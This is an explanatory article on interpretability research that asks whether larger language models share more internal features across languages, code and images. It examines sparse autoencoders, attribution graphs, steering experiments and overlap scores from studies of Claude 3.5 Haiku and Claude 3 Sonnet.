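# Do larger language models share more features across languages and modalities?

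## What a feature is and what it means to share one

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the text before it. Developers train most of these models on many languages and on computer code, and some models also take images as input. Interpretability researchers, who study how such networks work inside, have long wondered whether a model holds an idea once and uses it everywhere, or holds it separately for each language. Several studies report that larger models reuse more of their internal parts across languages and across text, code and images. Judging that claim requires knowing what an internal part is, how researchers find one, and what counts as reusing it.

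### Inside a language model

A language model works on tokens, which are words, fragments of words or punctuation marks, and turns each one into a vector, a long list of numbers. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, this vector passes through a stack of layers. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the process as a stream to which each layer adds a result computed from the current vector. The running total is called the residual stream, or the model's internal state at that layer.

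Each layer has an attention block, which moves information from earlier tokens to the current one, and a feedforward block (also called an MLP), which processes each token separately using simple units called neurons. After the last layer, a matrix converts the state into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the scores become probabilities for the next token.

The parameters are the numbers in the tables that the layers compute with. Training adjusts them, and once training ends they stay the same for every prompt. Researchers look for features in the internal state, which is different for every text.

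### Why researchers look for directions and not neurons

A single neuron seldom corresponds to a single idea. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) examined a tiny one-layer model with 512 neurons and found one neuron that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Such a neuron is called polysemantic, meaning that it responds to several unrelated things, and its activity alone does not reveal which of them is present.

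The usual explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more features than it has dimensions. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed how this can happen in *Toy Models of Superposition*. They trained very small networks to represent five artificial features, some more important than others, in two dimensions. When the features were active most of the time, the network represented only the two most important, each in its own dimension. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network represented four, arranged in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it represented all five, spread out like the corners of a pentagon.

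A space of *n* dimensions has room for only *n* exactly perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with *n*. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) uses three colours in a two-dimensional space as its simplest case. Representing features in nearly perpendicular directions causes interference, since strong activity in one feature looks like faint activity in its neighbours. Interference does little harm when features are rare, because two rare features are seldom active together. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore describes rare features as natural candidates for superposition, while frequent ones may need cleaner directions.

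If this is right, a feature is a direction in the space of internal states, and it need not line up with any one neuron. What qualifies a direction as a feature is less settled. Elhage and colleagues considered calling any function of the input a feature, which seemed too loose. They then considered any property that people can understand, but this would exclude properties that people do not understand yet. They leaned towards defining a feature as a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron, and they admitted that this is slightly circular. This definition also depends on model size, which makes it awkward to use when studying the effects of size.

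Most of the work on languages uses a less demanding definition, in which a feature is a direction that responds to one recognisable thing, such as a concept, a grammatical property or a language. A feature is language-specific if it is active almost only on text in one language, and shared if it is active for the same content in several. A shared feature that also responds to images is multimodal.

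### Sparse autoencoders

Nobody hands the researcher a list of these directions. The standard way to find them is a sparse autoencoder, a small second network that learns to rebuild the internal states of a finished model from a few active features at a time. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied one to the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a model made by the company Anthropic. In slightly simplified notation, it rebuilds an internal state *x* as

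$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_{i=1}^{F} f_i(x)\, d_i, \qquad f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(w_i \cdot x + c_i)$$

Here *F* is the number of features, *dᵢ* is the direction belonging to feature *i*, and *fᵢ(x)* is how active that feature is. The autoencoder computes *fᵢ(x)* by comparing *x* with a learned pattern *wᵢ*, adding a constant *cᵢ*, and setting any negative result to zero (the ReLU function). It then multiplies each direction by its activity and adds up the results and a fixed offset *b*.

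Training minimises the average, over many internal states, of

$$\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2 \;+\; \lambda \sum_{i} f_i(x)\,\lVert d_i\rVert$$

The left-hand term is the reconstruction error. The right-hand term penalizes feature activity, which pushes most features to zero on any given token. The researcher sets λ, which controls the tradeoff between accuracy and sparsity. The penalty includes the length of *dᵢ* because otherwise training could reduce the penalty by making every *fᵢ* tiny and every *dᵢ* long, without making the features any sparser.

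The full set of learned features is called a dictionary. In the dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet, fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, out of as many as 34 million, and together they accounted for at least 65% of the variation in the internal states. The dictionary doesn't capture the rest, so the model may have a feature for a concept even if the dictionary has none.

### Cross-layer transcoders and attribution graphs

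A sparse autoencoder describes the features in one layer but not what they go on to do. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) built the cross-layer transcoder to study this. Each of its features reads the internal state at one layer and helps reconstruct the output of the feedforward blocks at that layer and every later one, so the features can replace the neurons. For a single prompt, the researchers add back whatever the reconstruction missed and hold the attention patterns fixed, so that they can calculate the influence of one feature on another as a simple sum. The result is an attribution graph for that prompt, whose nodes are features, input tokens, error terms and possible outputs, and whose edges are the influences between them. A raw graph may have millions of edges, so they prune it. Their default settings remove about nine in ten nodes and reduce the behaviour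 explained by a fifth.

The graph describes the substitute network, so it provides only hypotheses about the real one. It shows what information attention moved, but not why. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) estimated in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

### Logit lens, activation patching, steering

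The logit lens is one of three simpler techniques that appear throughout the literature. A researcher applies the model's final conversion step to the state at a middle layer, skipping the remaining layers, to see which words score highest. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that these readings systematically favour certain words more than the final layer does. *The Latin Substrate* (2026) treats them as a sign of what one can decode from a state, not as direct evidence of cause.

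Activation patching means copying internal activity from one run of a model into another and seeing how the output changes. In Ferrando and colleagues' illustration, this changes a prediction from "Italy" to "France". Steering sets a chosen feature to an artificially high or low value while the model runs. When Templeton and colleagues held a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge at ten times its normal maximum, Claude 3 Sonnet began to describe itself as the bridge.

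### "Small" in English, French and Chinese

Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lighter Anthropic model, for the opposite of "small" in English, "petit" in French and "小" in Chinese. The Decoder's popular account, *Anthropic's "AI microscope" reveals how Claude plans ahead when generating poetry*, fairly summarizes the result by saying that the model activates one shared concept and then puts the answer into the right language. But "shared" can mean at least three things here, and the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

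The weakest claim is that the same feature is active on all the inputs. Lindsey and colleagues picked out 27 features that looked multilingual, and 20 of these were active on all three prompts. Because of this selection, 20 in 27 is not an estimate of the rate for the whole model. Activity also doesn't show that a feature affects the answer. A feature for smallness might be active on the Chinese prompt even though the model reaches its answer without using it.

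A stronger claim is that the same features drive the output, which attribution graphs can help test. Only 10 of the 27 features were important enough to survive pruning in the graphs for all three prompts. Those 10 are half of the features that were active on all three. The figure depends partly on the pruning threshold, because a feature that just misses it in French counts as missing from the French graph.

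The strongest claim about a shared feature is that changing it changes the model's behaviour in every language, and testing this requires intervening on the feature. Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the features for "opposite" and inserted features for "synonym" taken from an English prompt. The model then produced a synonym of "small" in the language of each prompt. Next they replaced the features for small size with features for heat, again from an English prompt, and the model gave the opposite of "hot" in English, French and Chinese. Features taken from English that have the expected effect in French and Chinese are good evidence of sharing, and much better evidence than features being active in several languages. Other features were language-specific. When the researchers exchanged the early features that track which language the text is in, the answer changed language while the question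 stayed the same.

However, the researchers had to amplify the borrowed features to six times their natural strength to get synonyms, although the effect began at about four times in each language. Ferrando and colleagues warn that cruder interventions, such as setting activity to zero or adding noise, can push a model into states it would not otherwise reach and so undermine the conclusions. The same concern applies to some degree here.

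Researchers can measure activity over thousands of paragraphs, whereas every intervention needs its own prompts and choice of features. This is why two scores that recur in the work on multilingual features measure only activity. The overlap score is the number of features active on both of two texts divided by the number active on either, and the language-entropy score measures how evenly a feature's activity is spread over languages. The same distinctions apply to images. The Golden Gate Bridge feature was active on images of the bridge, although Templeton and colleagues had trained their dictionary on text alone. This activity alone doesn't show whether the feature plays the same role in the model's computation for an image as for a sentence.

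### Four things called "scale"

Claims that sharing grows "with scale" may refer to model size, depth, the amount of training data, or the makeup of that data. Model size is the number of parameters, and depth is the number of layers. A model can gain parameters without gaining layers if its internal state gets longer or its layers get more neurons. Developers usually train larger models on more text, so model size and the amount of data tend to rise together. The makeup of the text may matter as well as the amount. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) retrains models with different proportions of English and other languages to see what effect the mixture has.

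Dictionary size is a property of the tool used to extract features, not of the model. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features on the same layer of 512 neurons. Templeton and colleagues trained three on Claude 3 Sonnet, with roughly 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features, and found that rarer concepts need a larger dictionary to get their own feature. A larger dictionary may therefore reveal features that a smaller one misses, even when the model is unchanged. Larger dictionaries can also contain more dead features, which never became active over a sample of ten million tokens. These made up about 2% of the smallest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary and about 65% of the largest.

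Researchers comparing two models also have to decide how large a dictionary to use for each, and there is no agreed rule. Ameisen and colleagues used up to 10 million features for a small 18-layer model and up to 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku. *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms* (2026) uses existing dictionaries, whose size relative to the model varies. The one for GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, has about 43 times as many features as the model's internal state has dimensions. Some developers also don't disclose model size. Anthropic did not report the size of Claude 3 Sonnet, for example, so outsiders cannot plot its number of features against its number of parameters.

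### Three views

Some researchers think larger models reuse more of the same features across languages, code and images, while smaller models keep more features tied to one language or to surface form. Others think large models process non-English languages through internal states that resemble English, which is called the English pivot hypothesis. Still others think small models already share features widely, and that something other than size, such as the training data, explains the differences.

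## The case that sharing grows with size: languages in Claude 3.5 Haiku

The view that larger models share more features across languages draws heavily on the study of Claude 3.5 Haiku that Lindsey and colleagues published in March 2025. Most of its multilingual section examines how Haiku gives the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. This is good evidence that Haiku uses the same features for the same job in all three languages, but it can't show whether a smaller model does so less. The study's only evidence on that point is a chart near the end of the section that compares Haiku with a smaller model.

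### How Haiku finds the opposite of "small"

Each of the three prompts stops just after an opening quotation mark, so the next word has to be the answer. Haiku's most likely next words are "large", "grand" and the Chinese word for "big".

Lindsey and colleagues split the task into an operation (finding an antonym), an operand (the word "small") and a language for the answer. They look in the attribution graphs for the features that correspond to each part. Several features often do nearly the same thing on a given prompt, so they group these features by hand and treat each group as a unit.

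The French graph has the most detailed description. The tokenizer splits "contraire" ("opposite") into "contr" and "aire", and the model puts them back together, which activates features for opposites that also respond to other languages. On the token "petit", a set of early features responds to the idea of small size. At the final quotation mark, antonym features become active in the middle layers. These are typically active just before the model predicts the opposite of a recent adjective. Together with the features for small size, they activate features that promote words for "large" in many languages. A weaker group promotes words about size in general.

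Other features represent the language. In the first few layers, at the same quotation mark, some features respond to an opening quotation mark in French text and others to the beginning of a French document. These features activate others that promote "large" in French, and the model outputs "grand". The English and Chinese graphs have broadly the same structure, with features for their own language in place of the French ones. However, Lindsey and colleagues see signs that English is Haiku's default output language.

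### Swapping one part at a time

An attribution graph describes the substitute network, so Lindsey and colleagues tested in Haiku itself whether the three parts can change independently. In each experiment, they set one group of features to a negative multiple of its usual activity, then switched on a replacement group at some multiple of its activity on a different prompt. They fixed the labels and groups before measuring any effects, so they could not pick the groups that happened to give the right answer.

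| What they swapped | Strength (old group, new group) | English prompt | French prompt | Chinese prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Opposite" for "synonym" | −5×, +6× | "little" | "minuscule" | Chinese for "tiny" |
| "Small" for "hot" | −0.5×, +1.5× | "cold" | "froid" | Chinese for "cold" |
| The prompt's language for another | −5×, +6× | Chinese for "big" | English "big" | French "grand" |

After the synonym swap, the features for saying "large" fell to a fifth of their usual activity or less in all three languages, while the features earlier in the chain did not change. The English answer, "little", is not quite a translation of the other two. One would expect this if the inserted features specify only the operation and the rest of the network determines the word.

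Many features on the token "hot" seem to respond just to the word itself, so Lindsey and colleagues chose the ones that most influenced the answer in the graph. With these in place, the features for saying "large" fell to 12% or less of their usual activity. The rest of the computation barely changed, with the antonym and language features staying between 99% and 110%.

The language swap disturbed other features a little more. The researchers measured five groups of features they had not changed directly. In two of the three prompts, only one group's activity fell, to 18% and 25% of its usual level. In the third, three groups fell, to 39%, 65% and 76%. So the language features affect some other features as well as the choice of output word, at least at this strength of intervention.

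The operand swap needed only one and a half times the natural activity of the "hot" features, so the concern about pushing a model outside its normal range applies mainly to the other two swaps. The synonym swap needed about the same high strength on the English prompt as in the other languages, so the high strength must have a cause other than moving features from English into another language.

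Another experiment in the same study suggests what that might be. Lindsey and colleagues gave Haiku a prompt about the capital of the state containing Dallas and replaced the Texas features with features for other places. Features for California or Georgia changed the answer to "Sacramento" or "Atlanta" at twice their natural strength, but features for China, British Columbia or the Byzantine Empire had to be set to eight times theirs to change it. The researchers suggest that features for places that aren't US states fit less naturally into the computation the prompt sets up. Synonym features may likewise fit badly in a prompt that asks for an opposite, whatever the prompt's language.

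The synonym and antonym features also resemble each other. Each feature compares the model's internal state with a learned pattern, and the patterns for synonym features all point partly in the same direction as those for antonym features. The directions that the two sets add to the model's state are hardly opposed. Exchanging the two sets therefore replaces one operation with a related one rather than reversing a single "same or opposite" direction.

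The changed answers also deserve more weight than the changed feature activity, because the researchers hold the altered features fixed up to a chosen layer. Up to that layer, the effects on other features agree with the graph by construction, so only the later layers and the final output can show that the graph is wrong. Ameisen and colleagues, who developed the technique, say they typically try several layers and report the one where the intervention has the greatest effect. The swaps therefore show that a group of features can control the answer in all three languages, but they are less informative about how much the group contributes without intervention.

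### The step that the graphs missed

One step remained unexplained in March 2025. The graph connected features for "small" to features for "large" but did not explain the change from one to the other. The antonym features seemed to work by changing what the model's attention heads attend to, but the method treats attention patterns as fixed. Lindsey and colleagues described this as a kind of counterexample to their own approach.

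Attention heads move information between tokens. For each token, a head scores every earlier token and copies more information from those with high scores. The team guessed that Haiku contains "opposite heads", which turn a concept into its opposite as they copy it, but could not test this.

Four months later, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, found a way to break the scores down. The score that a head gives to an earlier token *k* when it works on token *q* depends on the internal states at both tokens. Writing each state as a sum of features, as a sparse autoencoder does, gives

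$$x_q^{\top} W\, x_k \;\approx\; \sum_i \sum_j f_i(x_q)\, f_j(x_k)\; d_i^{\top} W\, d_j$$

where *W* is a matrix of the head's own parameters, *f* is the activity of a feature and *d* its direction. The approximation leaves out the fixed offset and whatever the autoencoder failed to reconstruct. Each term on the right is the contribution of one pair of features, with one feature at the token that is looking and one at the token it looks at. Sorting the terms by size shows which pairs make the head attend where it does.

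On the French prompt, a small set of attention heads was responsible for the step from "small" to "large". The important feature pairs included "opposite" features at the final token and adjective features at the earlier one. When Kamath and colleagues suppressed the "opposite" features in these heads, the model's preference for "grand" dropped sharply, and it began to predict "petit" or near-synonyms such as "peu" and "faible". Suppressing the adjective features had a similar but smaller effect.

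This fills the gap for French and makes the original account more convincing, because it gives a plausible mechanism by which the features that the March study identified as "antonym" features could produce antonyms. But Kamath and colleagues worked through this example in French and did not report whether the same heads are involved in English and Chinese. The synonym swap suggests that they might be, because the same features had the same effect in all three languages.

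### Beyond a single question

A model could share features for basic words like "small" and "opposite" and still keep most of its knowledge separate by language. Even for these words the sharing was partial, since only 10 of the 27 multilingual-looking features remained in all three graphs after pruning.

Lindsey and colleagues looked at three more prompts in the same languages, which asked for the colour of eggplants, the capital of Peru and the chemical symbol for gold. In each case they found a chain of features that were active in every language. For Peru, the chain ran from features for the country and for capitals to features for saying "Lima". These shared features made up between 0.8% and 2.6% of the nodes in a graph, but between 10% and 58% of the paths through the graph included them.

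So a disproportionate share of the paths passes through a very small number of shared features. That share varies widely, though, and at the low end nine in ten paths bypass the shared features that the researchers picked out. Some of those paths may pass through other shared features, while others may carry information about the language or format of the prompt, which the model also needs.

These counts could also understate the sharing. A dictionary may divide one concept among several narrow features, which interpretability researchers call feature splitting. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with the word "during" and found no feature active on all twelve, though the model was about to produce the same word each time. If a dictionary splits a concept partly by language, a French feature and a Chinese feature that do the same job will look language-specific.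 For this reason, Lindsey and colleagues regard the amount of generalization they can detect as a lower bound.

The researchers also did not choose their prompts at random. They describe their case studies as existence proofs, which show that a mechanism operates in certain contexts, and say the selection is biased towards cases where their tools worked. Estimating how much Haiku shares features across languages in general requires a measure that does not depend on hand-picked prompts.

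### The overlap test

For this purpose the researchers collected paragraphs on a wide range of topics and had Claude translate them into French and Chinese. For each paragraph and each translation, they recorded the set of features that were active anywhere in the text. They then compared the sets layer by layer. If *Fₗ(A)* is the set of features in layer *l* that are active somewhere in text *A*, the overlap score for two texts is

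$$\mathrm{overlap}_l(A,B) = \frac{|F_l(A)\cap F_l(B)|}{|F_l(A)\cup F_l(B)|}$$

The score is 1 if the same features are active on both texts and 0 if they have no active features in common. It is a demanding measure. Suppose 200 features are active on an English paragraph, 200 are active on its French translation, and 100 of these are the same. Each text shares half of its features with the other, but 300 different features are active across the two, so the score is 100/300, or about 0.33. In general, if two texts have equally many active features and share a fraction *p* of them, the score is *p*/(2 − *p*).

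Some features, such as those for common punctuation or token position, are active on almost any text, so even unrelated paragraphs would have some overlap. Lindsey and colleagues therefore computed the same score for pairs of unrelated paragraphs in the same two languages as a baseline. Overlap above the baseline has to come from something the paragraph and its translation have in common.

Most of what a paragraph shares with its translation is meaning, but not all of it. A translation usually keeps the original's numbers and, between English and French, the spelling of names. Features that respond to a particular number or name would be active on both versions but seldom on an unrelated paragraph, so the baseline does not remove them. They are probably a small part of the total, but they are a reason to expect English and French to overlap more than English and Chinese, regardless of how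 the model handles meaning.

The results follow the same pattern as the graphs. Features near the beginning and end of the model are highly language-specific, while those in the middle are shared much more often. Tokens differ between languages much more than concepts do, so this agrees with an older idea that a language model's early layers assemble tokens into words and concepts, its middle layers work on the concepts, and its late layers turn the result back into tokens.

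The absolute level of sharing is lower than talk of a shared core might suggest. The chart's vertical axis is marked only up to 0.3, a score at which each text shares a little under half of its active features with its translation, if both have equally many. So even in the layers with the most sharing, many of the features active on a French paragraph are not active on the English version. Some of this gap may come from feature splitting in the dictionary, and some from real differences in how Haiku represents the two texts.

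### Haiku and the 18-layer model

The same chart shows scores for a second, smaller model, with its own baseline. Lindsey and colleagues call it only "the smaller model" in the main text, but the chart labels it "18L". Ameisen and colleagues use the same label for a small 18-layer transformer on which they developed their methods, and the acknowledgements of the March study mention an 18-layer research model trained at Anthropic. Anthropic has not published either model's parameter count. The chart plots both models by relative depth, from 0 for the first layer to 1 for the last, so their middle layers line up.

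Haiku shares more than the 18-layer model for all three pairs of languages. The gap is small between English and French, where both models share a good deal, and larger between English and Chinese and between French and Chinese. Lindsey and colleagues emphasize the improvement for languages with different alphabets.

The larger gain for the pairs with Chinese is the most informative part of the comparison. English and French have thousands of words with similar spelling and tokens, so a model can share features between them by responding to form alone. English and Chinese have little form in common, so most of the overlap has to come from meaning. A larger gain for the pairs with Chinese is what we would expect if the additional features that Haiku shares are more abstract. If Haiku were only better at spotting similar words, the gain should have been larger between English and French.

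The figure that commentators usually quote comes from Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary for general readers published the same day as the technical study. In it, Anthropic wrote that Haiku shares "more than twice the proportion of its features between languages" compared with a smaller model. The technical study includes the chart and a written description, but it doesn't state this ratio. The summary doesn't specify which layers or languages the ratio refers to, or whether Anthropic subtracted the baselines first.

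The ratio could vary considerably depending on how it is calculated. With invented scores of 0.25 for the larger model and 0.15 for the smaller one, and a baseline of 0.05 for both, the raw ratio is 1.7, but the ratio after subtracting the baseline is 2. A ratio from the English-Chinese pair alone would be higher than one averaged over all the pairs, since the gap there is larger. "More than twice" is best read as a rough estimate of the effect's size in the layers and languages where it is clearest.

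The study and the summary both conclude that sharing rises "with scale". A more basic problem with this conclusion is that it rests on a comparison of only two models, which differ in many ways besides size. Haiku is a commercial product, and the 18-layer model is a research tool. They may have been trained on different data, in different amounts and with different proportions of French and Chinese. The dictionaries that the researchers used to find the features may also differ in size. A single pair of models is not enough to separate these influences from the effect of size, or to tell whether sharing increases steadily with size or levels off.

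The study is more cautious in some places than in others. In the discussion, Lindsey and colleagues say that the higher rate in Haiku suggests a link between general representations and "model capabilities", which is a weaker claim than one about size. They leave open how the mechanisms they found "evolve with scale". They also ask which kinds of computation we should expect languages to share, and whether a model trained on a more even mixture of languages would still have a default language.

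In its summary, Anthropic takes the results as evidence for "a kind of conceptual universality" and suggests that Claude can learn something in one language and apply it in another. This is a natural inference from shared features and may well be true. But Lindsey and colleagues did not teach Haiku anything in one language and test it in another, so the swaps and overlap scores do not directly establish it.

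### Text length and later work

In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (September 2025), Adam Jermyn and Wes Gurnee reported that the overlap score unexpectedly increases with the length of the texts, which raised the possibility that the original result was partly an artefact. Anthropic asks readers to treat these informal notes like remarks at a lab meeting.

They considered two explanations. Longer texts might accumulate more features that are faintly active by accident or unrelated to meaning, which would raise the score. Or the model might build a fuller representation of the content as it reads, so that later parts of a text and its translation would really have more in common.

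To decide between these, Jermyn and Gurnee compared the first sentences of paired English and French paragraphs, and then the last sentences. Last sentences are no longer than first sentences on average, so accidental activity should affect both equally, but the last sentences overlapped more. When they repeated the comparison with unrelated paragraphs, the last sentences overlapped less than the first. By the end of a paragraph, the active features are more specific to its subject. Both results favour the explanation that the model's representation becomes richer with more context.

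This makes the overlap score more credible as a measure of shared meaning, but harder to compare, because interpreting a score requires knowing the length of the text. The 2025 comparison of Haiku with the 18-layer model is unaffected if both read the same paragraphs, as the description of the experiment implies. But scores from studies that used paragraphs of different lengths are not directly comparable. Jermyn and Gurnee did not report whether the increase with length is the same for small and large models.

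In *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs*, researchers outside Anthropic trained models on different mixtures of languages and applied cross-layer transcoders to them. They found nearly identical representations across languages, with language-specific processing in the later layers, and they could change the output language by intervening on a few language features there. In Haiku, the successful language swap involved features in the first few layers. The two findings are compatible because those early features activate late features for saying a word in a particular language. The agreement is encouraging because the models and the researchers were different. However, the experiment varied the training data and not the model size, so it supports the claim that languages share features but not the claim that larger models share more.

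There is no known repeat of the size comparison on later Claude models. The closest evidence is an Anthropic finding about pictures made of text. A feature that is active on the eyes of a face drawn in keyboard characters is also active on eyes in drawings written as SVG code, a text format for images, and on mentions of eyes in prose in several languages. Anthropic found such features in models throughout the range from Claude 3.5 Haiku to the newer and more capable Claude Sonnet 4.5, but their presence does not show how much each model shares across languages and modalities.

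## The case that features grow more abstract: concepts, code and images in Claude 3 Sonnet

The overlap score measures how many features two texts share, but not what those features respond to. Another argument that sharing grows with model size is based on individual features. Researchers have found features in a large model that respond to one idea in many languages, in pictures and in computer code. Most of the features they described in a tiny model respond to scripts, formats and particular words.

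The large model is Claude 3 Sonnet, which Templeton and colleagues examined in May 2024, ten months before the Haiku study. Their paper reached a preprint server only in May 2026, but the experiments date from 2024. Sonnet was then Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model, and nobody knew whether sparse autoencoders would work on a model that large, as they had on small ones. The team trained its three dictionaries, the largest with 34 million features, on the middle layer, where it expected to find abstract features. Because of that choice, the study is good evidence that such features exist but not of how common they are.

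### The Golden Gate Bridge in six languages

One feature in the largest dictionary responds to the Golden Gate Bridge. To check this description, Templeton and colleagues asked Claude 3 Opus to grade about 1,000 cases in which the feature was active, from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (an exact match). The text matched the description closely when the feature was strongly active. The feature also responded weakly to similar bridges and other San Francisco landmarks.

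These grades show that the bridge is usually present when the feature is active. It is harder to test whether the feature is active whenever the bridge comes up, because there is no unbiased way to generate text about a concept. As a basic check, the researchers took the first sentence of the Wikipedia article on the bridge in Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Russian, Vietnamese and Greek, and deleted any English in brackets. In all six, the bridge feature was the most active feature on average.

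These languages name the bridge differently. Chinese, Russian and Vietnamese translate "golden gate", Greek spells out the English sounds, and the Japanese and Korean sentences do both. A feature for the spelling or sound of the name could not cover them all.

However, four other features are highly active alongside the bridge feature on the word "Bridge" in the English phrase "The Golden Gate Bridge". One responds to the word "bridge" in several languages, one to phrases containing "Golden Gate", one to the word for bridge in the names of particular bridges (including German ones), and one to the names of landmarks such as Machu Picchu. Abstract features that respond to a meaning are therefore active on the same token as narrower ones that respond to a phrase or a kind of name, so finding an abstract feature doesn't tell us what proportion of the model's features are abstract.

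### Pictures and a text-only dictionary

The bridge feature also activates on pictures of the bridge, although the dictionary was trained only on text. The study's abstract describes this as "generalizing to images despite text-only training", which is easy to misread because the model itself was trained on images too.

The distinction matters because a picture can activate the feature only if the model represents it in a way that matches a pattern the dictionary learned from text. The dictionary's training did not encourage this match, so it must come from the model.

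A dictionary trained on both text and images would have left more room for doubt about whether its features were multimodal. Bricken and colleagues conjecture that a dictionary with too few features will cover several similar directions with one broad feature. If Sonnet had one direction for the bridge in text and a nearby one for it in pictures, such a dictionary might have merged them into a single feature that looked multimodal.

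Some of the 34 million features could respond to a picture by accident. The researchers found that some features were strongly active on many images regardless of content. To remove these, they discarded every feature that was also active on a picture of the singer Taylor Swift. The strongest remaining features for a picture of the bridge were the bridge feature itself, two features for places and phone numbers in San Francisco, and one for landmarks and nature trails. Four features so closely related to the subject are unlikely to have been active by accident.

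Other features link pictures and text that do not look alike. A feature for insecure code is active on discussions of security flaws, on code that contains them, and on pictures of people getting past security measures. A feature for software backdoors is active on pictures of hidden cameras and of jewellery with a concealed USB drive. It is also active on advertisements for keystroke recorders, though some of that response could come from any readable words in the pictures.

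Templeton and colleagues collected the images by hand, mostly from Wikimedia Commons, so their sample cannot establish how often text features carry over to images in general. They trained the dictionary only on text, so it would miss any features that Sonnet uses only for images. The results show that the model's representations of text and images overlap, but not by how much. They also come from one model trained on both, so they do not show whether separately trained vision and language models develop similar representations.

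### What steering adds

The researchers also steered the features, to test whether they play a part in the model's output. To do this, they split the internal state at each token into the part that the dictionary reconstructs and the remainder. They then set one feature to a chosen value *v* and left the remainder alone, which amounts to

$$x' = x + (v - f_i(x))\, d_i$$

The state moves only along the feature's direction *dᵢ*. Steering is a fair test of the label because the researchers based the label on texts in which the feature was active, then steered on prompts in which it was not. Besides the bridge feature, they steered one for transport infrastructure, such as trains, ferries and tunnels. When they set this feature to five times its natural maximum, the model mentioned a bridge where it otherwise would not have.

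Interesting effects usually required setting a feature outside its natural range. The researchers suspect this is because they changed one feature at a time, when several related features would normally be active together. When they set a feature to about a hundred times its natural maximum, the model tended to produce nonsense, such as one token repeated indefinitely.

The steering examples in the study are English conversations and computer code, so the evidence from other languages and pictures shows only that the bridge feature is active there, not that it affects the model's output. The swaps in Haiku are stronger evidence of an effect across languages, since features from an English prompt changed the answer in French and Chinese.

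### Errors in code

Code allows more exact tests than bridges do, because one can say precisely whether a program is correct. Templeton and colleagues began with a short Python function that should add two numbers called "left" and "right" but misspells "right" as "rihgt". One feature in the smallest dictionary activated at the misspelling and stayed active almost continuously afterwards. Many descriptions would fit that behaviour, so they varied the input to rule out the wrong ones.

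| Input | Code-error feature | Description it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| The same misspelling in C and Scheme programs | Active | Errors in Python |
| The same misspelling in an English request for directions | Inactive | Typos in general, or this particular typo |
| A division by zero, and an instruction to repeat something −1 times | Active | Typos in code |

The tests are convincing only in combination. The string "rihgt" appears in all three programs, so a feature for that string would also be active in Python, C and Scheme. But the same string in the English sentence does not activate the feature, which rules out that explanation. The feature also activates on the division by zero, which contains no misspelled word. The inputs that activate the feature are all programs with something wrong in them.

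The passages that activated the feature most also included programs that add text to a number, write to an invalid memory address or exit with an error code. Templeton and colleagues concluded that the feature represents a broad variety of errors in code, though they suspect Sonnet has many other features for particular kinds of error.

Steering agreed with this description. When the researchers gave the model a correct function and set the feature to three times its maximum, the model invented an error message. When they gave it the faulty function and set the feature to minus five times its maximum, the model predicted the result the program would have given without the mistake. When they also added the marker Python displays when it is ready for new code, the model rewrote the function correctly. They caution that this last result depends on the details of the prompt.

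The feature might stand for "this program will fail" rather than "this code is wrong", since both labels fit most of these results equally well. Nearly all the examples are programs that would stop or report an error, and none is a plain mistake of logic, such as a function called "add" that subtracts. The rewritten function is some evidence for "this code is wrong", the broader label. Both labels are much more abstract than a misspelling, so the choice between them doesn't affect the case for abstraction, but this example shows that the description of a feature depends heavily on which inputs researchers try.

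### Functions that add

Another feature in the smallest dictionary responds to functions that perform addition. It is active on the name "bar" when the program defines "bar" to add two numbers, but not when "bar" multiplies them, so it cannot be responding to the name alone.

A feature that responds to any nearby plus sign would pass that test too. The researchers therefore wrote programs in which "bar" does no arithmetic itself and calls another function. When "bar" calls a function that adds, the feature is active on "bar". In the other program, one function adds and another multiplies, and "bar" calls the one that multiplies. The feature is then inactive on "bar", even though the program still contains a plus sign. To distinguish these cases, the model has to connect "bar" to the function it calls and that function to the operation it performs. This is strong evidence that the feature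 responds to what the code does.

The researchers then gave the model a function that multiplies its inputs and asked for the result with 1 and 2. Normally the model answered 2. When they set the addition feature to five times its maximum, it answered 3 and said that the function returns the sum of its inputs.

Other code features in Sonnet are far less general. Features for basic Python syntax carried over to some degree to Java, a related language, but not to more distant ones such as Haskell. Templeton and colleagues hypothesized that abstract features are more likely to span many programming languages, but the code-error feature was the only concrete example they had found. Supporting a claim about large models in general would require comparing the proportions of broad and narrow features, which the study does not estimate.

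### Active features and influential ones

Such a comparison would also need to decide which features count. The most active features on a prompt are often not the ones that most affect the answer. The direct way to measure a feature's effect is ablation, which means setting it to zero and seeing how the output changes, but this takes a separate run of the model for each feature at each token. Templeton and colleagues also used a cheaper estimate called attribution. To find out how feature *i* contributes to the choice of one next word over another, they computed

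$$\mathrm{attribution}_i = f_i(x)\; d_i \cdot \nabla_x (\ell_a - \ell_b)$$

where *ℓₐ* and *ℓ_b* are the model's scores for the two words. The gradient on the right measures how sensitive the difference in scores is to each part of the internal state. A feature gets a large value if it is active and its direction matters to this choice.

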